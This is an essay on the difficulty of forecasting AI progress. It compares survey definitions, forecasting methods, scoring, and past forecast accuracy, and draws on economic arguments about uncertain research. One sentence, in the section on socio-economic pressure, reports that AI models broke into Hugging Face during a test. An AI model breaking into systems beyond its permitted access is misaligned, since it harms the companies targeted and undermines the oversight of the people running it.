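# Why AI progress is hard to forecast: research that must be tried, and the economic and social pressures around it

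## What does a forecast of AI progress predict?

A forecast of AI progress is an estimate of what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by a given date, or of how soon they will be able to do a given task. Investors, heads of AI companies and government officials make plans that rely on these estimates. The forecasts now mostly concern large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write computer code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Researchers call a system that does this last kind of work an agent.

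Published forecasts differ widely. In one survey from the autumn of 2026, more than a fifth of the researchers said that human-level AI already exists. In another, published weeks earlier, the central estimate for when machines will be able to do every occupation was 2098. The forecasts differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they are answering different questions, so a date means little to a reader who does not know which question was asked.

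### Four things that people forecast

The narrowest forecasts concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers score AI systems. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, relays a forecast about FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. In that forecast, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would score 55% on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Anyone can check such a forecast when the date comes, but it is less clear how useful a high-scoring model would be outside the test. Some models have probably seen the test questions in training, and the report describes a study in which an agent wrote working code that still needed a lot of human effort before a real project could use it.

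A time horizon comes somewhat closer to measuring real work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives agents software tasks and establishes how long skilled people need for each. It then estimates the length of task at which an agent succeeds a stated share of the time, usually half. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the policy research organisation RAND, cites METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Bengio and colleagues, writing at about the same time, give 30 minutes for AI systems. These figures differ about tenfold but may hardly disagree, because the first is for 50% success and the second for 80%. The models behind them may also differ.

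The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of time horizons made in April and May 2026 by the institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on short-term questions) and members of the public. The median expert expected the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had nearly reached that before the survey closed. The median expert gave even odds of an eight-hour horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. An eight-hour horizon is not equivalent to a worker's day, because METR's tasks leave out much of what makes real software work messy, such as incomplete information and coordination with others, and many employers would not accept one failure in five.

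Forecasts of broad ability are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. No single test settles whether AGI has arrived, so the definitions below matter.

Economic forecasts predict the use of AI. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. An ability can exist for years before it affects figures like these. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability's first existence, its deployment in common products, and its measurable effect on society. They note that productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. On their account, a computer scientist who predicts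 AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. They also warn against assuming the same delay for AI, because software spreads much faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months.

### How the wording moves the date

The clearest evidence that wording affects forecasts comes from AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers, which began in 2016. In the 2023 round, described by Katja Grace and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined answer was a 50% chance by 2047. The same survey also asked about "full automation of labor", which AI Impacts defines as the point at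 which, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. The journal version of the paper gives a 50% chance of that by 2116.

The two answers are inconsistent. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 45 years and full automation of labor a 50% chance within 122. In the latest round, from December 2024, the dates were 2042 for high-level machine intelligence and 2098 for full automation, as Portfolio reports, and the researchers who ran it say they do not know why the gap is so large. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as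 capability, but AI Impacts asked about what "could be built", so this does not seem to explain the gap. Many respondents seem to picture something different when they think of tasks than when they think of whole jobs, and not to have reconciled the two.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much longer definition. AGI must be a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel estimated the chance that, before 2100, most of its members would agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%, and gave 2050 as the central year if it happens.

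Looser definitions tend to come with earlier dates. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 post, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 50% chance by 2034. He forecasts the economic effect separately, using a "diffusion gap", the time between AI being able to do those jobs and actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, covers a survey that used an even looser definition: a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of 103 researchers, 22.3% said AGI in this sense already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

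These forecasts come from different people as well as using different wording, so definitions can't account for the whole spread from "already" to 2050. The survey of 103 people is small, and the 2024 round of the larger series had 1,580 respondents, a response rate of about 10%. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, where members of the public enter predictions, need precise criteria that somebody can check. Sarma and colleagues think this makes the target narrower and easier to hit, and so makes the forecast date earlier. The Metaculus median was about 2033 in early 2026.

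### Inputs and methods

Bengio and colleagues name three direct inputs to progress: compute, algorithms and data. Compute is the amount of computation that developers use to train, test or run AI systems, and the amount used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute into performance, and one 2024 study found that they became two to six times more efficient each year. Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Progress also depends on the researchers who find better algorithms and on the money that pays for the researchers and everything else. In early 2026, a leading training run cost about $500 million in compute alone.

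Forecasters turn such facts into predictions in three main ways.

**Trend extrapolation** continues a past rate of change. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how well language models did text-based tasks from real jobs. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, they calculate, models will complete most such tasks at a minimally sufficient quality 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. This is a conditional forecast, which holds only if the trend continues. The method uses real observations but cannot foresee a break in the trend.

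**Expert judgement** covers surveys, panels and forecasting platforms. People can consider things that no chart shows, including the chance that a trend will break. Their answers also depend on how a question is worded, as the occupation question shows. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis, based on limited data, in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast.

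**Explicit models** calculate an outcome from inputs through stated steps. The best-known is "Biological Anchors", which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation would match the human brain, projected when developers could afford that much, and arrived at a median of about 2050. Critics of such a model can see which number to dispute. But estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to them move the date by decades.

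In practice, forecasters combine these methods. Alexander starts from METR's time-horizon trend, which would take AI past human performance near the early end of his range. He then uses his judgement to spread the dates, earlier in case AI speeds up its own development and later in case the current approach stalls.

### Medians, intervals and scores

A careful forecaster gives a range of dates with a probability for each. The median is the date by which they give the event a 50% chance of happening. An 80% interval runs from the date by which they give it a 10% chance to the date by which they give it 90%. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so their 80% interval began only four years after the survey. Alexander gives 25% by 2027 and 75% by 2045, a 50% interval of 18 years.

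The panel's 2050 date for AGI is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, a caveat headlines usually omit. The median expert puts the chance of that arrival at 80%. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Their even-odds date would fall where the conditional chance is 62.5%, sometime between 2050 and 2065 (the panel's 75% mark). Their 80% interval would not end before 2100.

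To compare forecasts with what happened, researchers often use the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to some model passing a benchmark threshold this year. If it passes, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower is better, and somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. The formula rewards honesty. A forecaster who really believes 70% should expect an average of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21; by claiming 90% they would expect 0.25.

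One forecast's score is weak evidence of skill, since events that a good forecaster gives a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. Telling skill from luck takes many resolved questions, and questions about AGI may take decades to resolve. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, adds a difficulty with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year. It will happen about once in 50 years, and until it does, a forecaster who says 0% will have a better record than one who says 2%. Even after 49 quiet years and one catastrophe, their scores will be close, with a total squared error of 0.98 for the forecaster who said 2% and 1 for the one who said 0%.

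### Risk, uncertainty and the two difficulties

These scores raise an older question about what a probability is worth when nothing like the event has happened before. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, people know the odds, either by calculation, as with dice, or from a long record of similar cases. His example was a champagne maker who knows that a nearly constant share of bottles will burst and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, the case is too unlike others for people to get the odds from past cases. Forecasting whether a model will gain a few points on a familiar benchmark next year is fairly close to risk, while forecasting the arrival of AGI is much nearer to uncertainty.

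Not everyone accepts that the distinction should change what a forecaster does. On the Bayesian view, a probability expresses a degree of belief, which a person can hold about anything and revise as evidence comes in. Sempere replies that this works well only if the forecaster has considered the possibility that turns out to be true. He suspects that with AI forecasters often have not, since hardly anyone saw the rise of large language models coming. He does not conclude that people should stop giving probabilities, because alternatives such as writing scenarios may depend even more on knowing the shape of events in advance. That seems right, but the risk of overlooking what actually happens is a reason to treat a 50% probability of AGI as much less precise than a 50% probability of a benchmark result.

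AI forecasts can't rely on known odds, partly because technical success, meaning that a research attempt achieves its goal, is hard to foresee. For instance, language models' performance at adding large numbers jumped once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than only improving steadily as developers made the models bigger. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how predictable such jumps are, and that it can take a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model.

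The other difficulty is socio-economic pressure, meaning the money, competition, public opinion and government action that speed up, slow down or redirect research. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. By mid-September, according to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had told staff that he was open to slowing the company's pace, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had publicly called for slower development. Michael Deng of Bloomberg Economics wrote that safety was an increasingly direct constraint on developing leading models.

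## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Some of the first forecasts were badly wrong. In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They thought a carefully selected group of scientists could make a significant advance on problems such as machine use of language in a single summer. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The majority view in a survey Donald Michie published in 1973 was more cautious and has held up much better than Simon's forecast. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reports that most respondents put something like human-level machine intelligence at least 50 years away.

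In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of old predictions, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, more than a third placed it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and much like earlier predictions whose dates had already passed without human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could only use published predictions, which probably overrepresent people with something striking to say. Surveys and tournaments, which ask many people the same question, have since given researchers better evidence.

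### Dates that nobody can score yet

Nobody can yet check a forecast that human-level AI will arrive around 2050, but researchers can track how such forecasts change. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that its median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The AI Impacts surveys, which used a stricter definition, initially produced later dates. The 352 researchers who responded to the 2016 round, 21% of those invited, gave a date of about 2061. The date was almost the same in the 2022 round, at 2060, but moved to 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the December 2024 round.

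ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, researchers also moved their forecasts for many narrower milestones substantially earlier that year. Forecasters who have taken all the available evidence into account should mostly make small revisions, about as often in one direction as the other. A forecast that moves 13 years earlier in one year suggests that the 2022 respondents had given too little weight to something they would learn within months.

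Forecast dates have also moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that gave a date of 2060. Some of its respondents had also taken part in 2016, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. On Metaculus, the median date for a first general AI system was still decades away in 2020. It had moved earlier, to roughly 2031, by the end of 2024, and then later, to about 2033, by early 2026.

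### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a firmer test, because some of its questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The Institute rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The questions covered nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on them.

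Three of the AI questions concerned benchmarks. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages of text. A fourth asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

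| Result reached | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events given a 9% chance sometimes happen, so no single row is strong evidence of poor judgement. But all eight probabilities are under 50%, and forecasters with good judgement would have been too high on some questions and too low on others. The four results share a cause, rapid improvement in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses would be.

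The superforecasters' general skill did not help them here. Across all 38 questions, they and the domain experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat trend extrapolation.

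### A survey about 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website run by Sage, asked people to forecast what AI would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The 421 forecasters came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much sooner than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

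| Question | Value at start | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software issues | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
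| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7B | $16B | $30.4B | 57.7% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 13 too low on OSWorld and 20 too low on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when it believed the outcome was 66.3%, a figure it later corrected. The most striking error was on revenue, which the median forecaster underestimated by almost half with only a year to go.

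Fewer than half of the forecasters also gave 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the outcome (the OSWorld share may rest on the uncorrected outcome), so respondents judged their uncertainty about test scores roughly correctly. Only 57.7% of the revenue intervals contained the outcome, so respondents were overconfident about revenue.

The data don't support treating a forecaster's accuracy on next year's benchmarks as evidence for their longer-term dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that its forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks and had a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence, which "naively" suggests that the world is on track for 2030. But those who expected human-level machine intelligence after 2030 did as well on the benchmarks as those who expected it sooner, and slightly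 better if anything, although the difference could easily be chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risks.

### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. He also says that detailed statements are more useful to think with than vague ones, but less likely to be true.

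The scenario was detailed enough to grade. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved as a percentage of the predicted speed. The aggregate was about 65%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives 75%, but seven of them were about compute, so the project averaged by category instead. The AI Futures Project was grading its own scenario, although it published the individual grades.

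The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions varied widely. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score then was 74.5%, a rise about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The graders judged most of the qualitative predictions, which were easier to get right, to be on pace, including the one that AI agents would impress in demonstrations but prove unreliable in practice. The race was closer than predicted. AI 2027 gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the forecasters later estimated the real lead among the top American companies at zero to two months.

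Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who worked with him on the newer scenario, praises the earlier one as almost entirely right and lists some exceptions. AI beat human players at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, three years before Kokotajlo expected. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had expected this in mid-2024. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he forecast did not happen. Alexander is a sympathetic judge, and a long narrative lets him choose which statements to count.

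### The expert panel

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems between them. The forecast was still far too low, but a rise from one correct answer to five is less dramatic than a jump to the score expected in 2030.

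Time horizons also rose faster than the panel forecast. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when that survey opened in April 2026. Less than three weeks later, the Mythos preview had achieved most of the rise the panel expected by December.

### Misjudging one's own speed

Even people who use AI every day can misjudge how much it helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

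METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". That is fair, because the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, with its lower end close to no effect, while the developers' estimates were about 40 percentage points away from the measured result. The study also tested early-2025 tools on programmers who knew their projects very well, and such programmers may have less to gain from them.

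In a follow-up, METR (2026) tried to update the estimate with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time (the interval ran from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those in the study, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI helped most were therefore the most likely to be missing.

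The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which are easy to run but depend on the judgement that the trial called into question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more value they produced were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR thinks value is the better measure because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less, such as building an unnecessary dashboard. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

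This matters for forecasts because many people expect AI to speed up AI research. *AI 2027* had to lower its estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025, which is the main reason this part of the scenario fell behind schedule.

### Where the errors came from

Technical surprise explains some of the largest misses on capability. In December 2024, while the AI Digest survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after it was about 10% too high. The overall median of 40% was nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled out. The o3 result also led Epoch AI's own analyst to forecast too high. He expected scores clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought that even 75%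 was reasonable. Forecasters can also react too little to individual releases. This may have happened on Cybench, where some respondents reasoned from how hard the tasks looked instead of continuing the trend of past scores.

Forecasters also misjudged the companies. Many lowered their cybersecurity forecasts because they thought AI developers would avoid publishing high scores, which might attract scrutiny. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' danger in several areas. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance to a rise in cybersecurity and 65% to one in model autonomy, and both happened. The median was only 30% for a rise from "medium" to "high" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which also happened. Many had argued that models would not invent new threats, but OpenAI's definition also covered models that gave useful help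 to people with basic training, which forecasters had underestimated.

Many forecasters underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. They assumed it would grow two to three times in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Some may also have misunderstood the question, which concerned annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve). That figure is well above the year's total when a company is growing fast. The starting figure was out of date too, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true combined total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI found that even tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the survey, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and "much too bearish" about revenue,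 which she had forecast at about $17 billion.

Forecasters overestimated how many people would name AI as the country's most important problem. The 2% forecast in the table was about three times the outcome. The few who forecast more than 5% often expected job losses or safety fears to push AI up the list of national problems. The question is a poor measure of concern, because someone can dislike AI a great deal and still name the cost of living as the most important problem.

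The remaining errors came from the questions or, in one case, from a faulty graph. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk areas in April 2025, so one question in the AI Digest survey never got an answer. A major update to OSWorld in July changed most of its tasks, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. For FrontierMath, the starting score came from OpenAI's own tests and the final one from Epoch AI, whose scores are often lower. METR's time horizons advanced at about the pace of a central scenario in the *AI 2027* model, but at only two-thirds of the pace on the published graph, because the graph was wrong.

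Errors can arise when forecasts are reported. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, presented one result as a 28% chance of slow AI progress. A reader objected that panellists had only judged which of three scenarios would match reality best, and the Institute agreed to correct the wording. Loosely worded questions also make it easy for forecasters to claim success. The State of AI Report (2026), which grades its own predictions each year, counted as correct its prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake American ones on a major leaderboard, after a Chinese model reached first place on one web-development ranking. The report acknowledges that this was not a general lead.

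### Do forecasters always underestimate?

Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that capabilities "often emerge faster than experts expect". The record does not support the stronger claim, which people sometimes draw from this, that forecasters always underestimate AI.

Broad groups of experts and superforecasters have tended to underestimate AI benchmark scores. Their forecasts were too low in the 2022 tournament and again on LiveCodeBench Pro, and most of the progress they expected in time horizons over a year arrived within weeks. The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so their low AI forecasts didn't reflect a general pessimism about technology. For example, they forecast that machines would remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

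People who follow AI closely and expect fast progress have a more mixed record. The AI Digest survey and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Cotra's forecasts for 2025 were too high on nearly every benchmark. Simon's 1965 forecast was off by decades, and the programmers in METR's trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

In early 2026, AI progress was faster than some forecasters expected. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the test had few long tasks left and the 95% interval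 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. An analyst in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also underestimated progress. They write that one model beating expectations would have been little reason to change their mind, because some variation is normal, but several in a row were a better reason.

Underestimates also become apparent sooner than overestimates. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a forecast for December that is too low may fail by May, but one that is too high cannot fail until the year ends. The panel's 14% forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro failed within weeks, while the 88% forecast for SWE-bench Verified looked possible all year. In the middle of any year, the forecasts known to have failed will therefore tend to be underestimates, whatever the final balance. The 2026 AI Digest survey, which closed to new forecasts on 25 January 2026,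 will allow a fairer count once the year is over.

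## Why can a research result not be known before the work is done?

Forecasts made after OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath score in December 2024 were much higher than earlier ones because the later forecasters knew the result. Some thinkers argue that surprises like this are unavoidable, since nobody can know what research will find until somebody has done it. The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument of this kind.

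### Popper's argument

Popper published *The Poverty of Historicism* as journal papers in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. "Historicism" was his name for the belief that history follows laws from which social scientists can work out its future course. The papers argued only that this was a poor method. In the preface to the book, which the blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he claimed to have refuted it "for strictly logical reasons". His argument, in short, is:

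1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Few people dispute that knowledge influences history, and Popper thought that even those who see ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept it. An article on Mises Wire identifies the key step in his argument as the claim that nobody can predict future knowledge. The reasoning is that a complete prediction of a discovery contains the discovery. Anyone who could have written down the theory of relativity in 1900 would already have discovered it, five years before Einstein. Popper applied the same reasoning to calculating machines, which he thought could not predict their own future results either.

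This argument shows that nobody can describe a discovery in full before making it, but people can still know that a discovery of some kind is likely, or roughly how often such discoveries happen. In 1941, physicists could calculate that certain materials would sustain a chain reaction, though nobody had yet produced one and nobody knew the best way to make the materials. The argument's conclusion is also stronger than its premises support. If knowledge influences history strongly but not completely, some of history's course may still be predictable, and different discoveries may lead to the same result. Robert Fulton and several other inventors built working steamboats within a few years of one another, so forecasting steamboats did not require knowing what any one of them would think of.

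There is some evidence that the rate of invention is more regular than its content. *The Economics of Invention* (Nelson, 1959) reviewed earlier research on invention and reported that in several industries, the number of patents rose soon after the founding breakthrough, peaked and then fell. The yearly number of patent applications in the United States also closely followed the number of technically trained people. Patent counts are a crude measure, since a trivial patent counts as much as an important one. Nelson accepted that invention might look almost mechanical as a broad average, but thought that "invention in the small is anything but mechanical, automatic, and predictable".

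Popper's argument doesn't explain why it is hard to predict whether a particular experiment will work, because anyone can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question without having made the discovery. A forecaster can give a new training method a 30% chance of improving a model and be well calibrated over many such guesses. But these guesses are often poor, partly because of how research produces results.

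### Research as the production of information

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) treated research as production whose output is information. Other kinds of production can also be uncertain. In farming, for example, the same seed and labour may yield a large or small harvest depending on the rain. But Arrow thought research was risky by definition, because nobody can perfectly predict the information it will produce from the money, people and equipment that go into it. If a laboratory could work out the result from its inputs, it would already have the information and would not need to run the project.

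The same problem makes research results hard to buy. Buyers cannot know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Arrow suggested that buyers might instead rely on the average past value of that class of information. Forecasters do something similar when they use a base rate, which is how often a given kind of event has happened in the past. Because a base rate gives little information about any particular case, it works better for forecasting a hundred experiments than for forecasting one.

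Arrow's argument allows for some projects being more uncertain than others, and Nelson's survey gives some idea of the range. Attempts to improve an existing product are fairly predictable, unlike attempts at a marked advance. When a consulting firm surveyed 120 large companies, the median company said 60% of its research projects never led to a product or process in commercial use, and no company put the share below 50%. At a number of British companies, the correlation between managers' estimates of a project's return and its actual return was only 0.13, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

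These figures overstate how often research failed, because companies also drop inventions that work but would not sell, and returns depend on customers as well as technology. A RAND study of military projects gives more direct evidence. Engineers who estimated the cost of airframes, engines and electronics from paper designs were often wrong by a factor of five or more. Their estimates improved considerably once they had tested a prototype.

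The history of hybrid corn shows how early evidence can mislead. Nineteenth- and early twentieth-century breeders inbred corn in search of a strain with predictable, profitable yields. The inbred plants bred true but became weaker, so the breeders dropped the approach. The geneticist George Harrison Shull kept inbreeding corn because he wanted pure strains for experiments and did not care about the harvest. When he crossed his sickly purebred plants with one another, the offspring were both vigorous and predictable. The breeders had interpreted their own results reasonably, but they had no reason to try the crosses that would have shown the value of inbreeding.

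### Trying several approaches at once

When nobody can tell which approach will work, researchers can try several. Arrow argued that they know least at the start, when no line of work looks much better than another, and that each study makes the choice clearer. He concluded that they should begin with a wide variety of studies and drop the less promising ones as they learn more.

The standard example is the American atomic bomb project, which in 1942 had five methods of producing material for a bomb, each likely to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". According to Nelson, electromagnetic separation, which had seemed relatively unpromising, was the first method to produce material in quantity, while gaseous diffusion, the early favourite, did not do so until after the war.

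The economist F. M. Scherer (2011) gives a less tidy account in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Gaseous diffusion, one of the two favourites in December 1941, helped produce the material for the Hiroshima bomb in combination with electromagnetic separation. The other favourite, the centrifuge, proved unworkable at the time, though poorer countries later preferred it. In both accounts, the experts' initial ranking was a poor guide to which method would deliver first.

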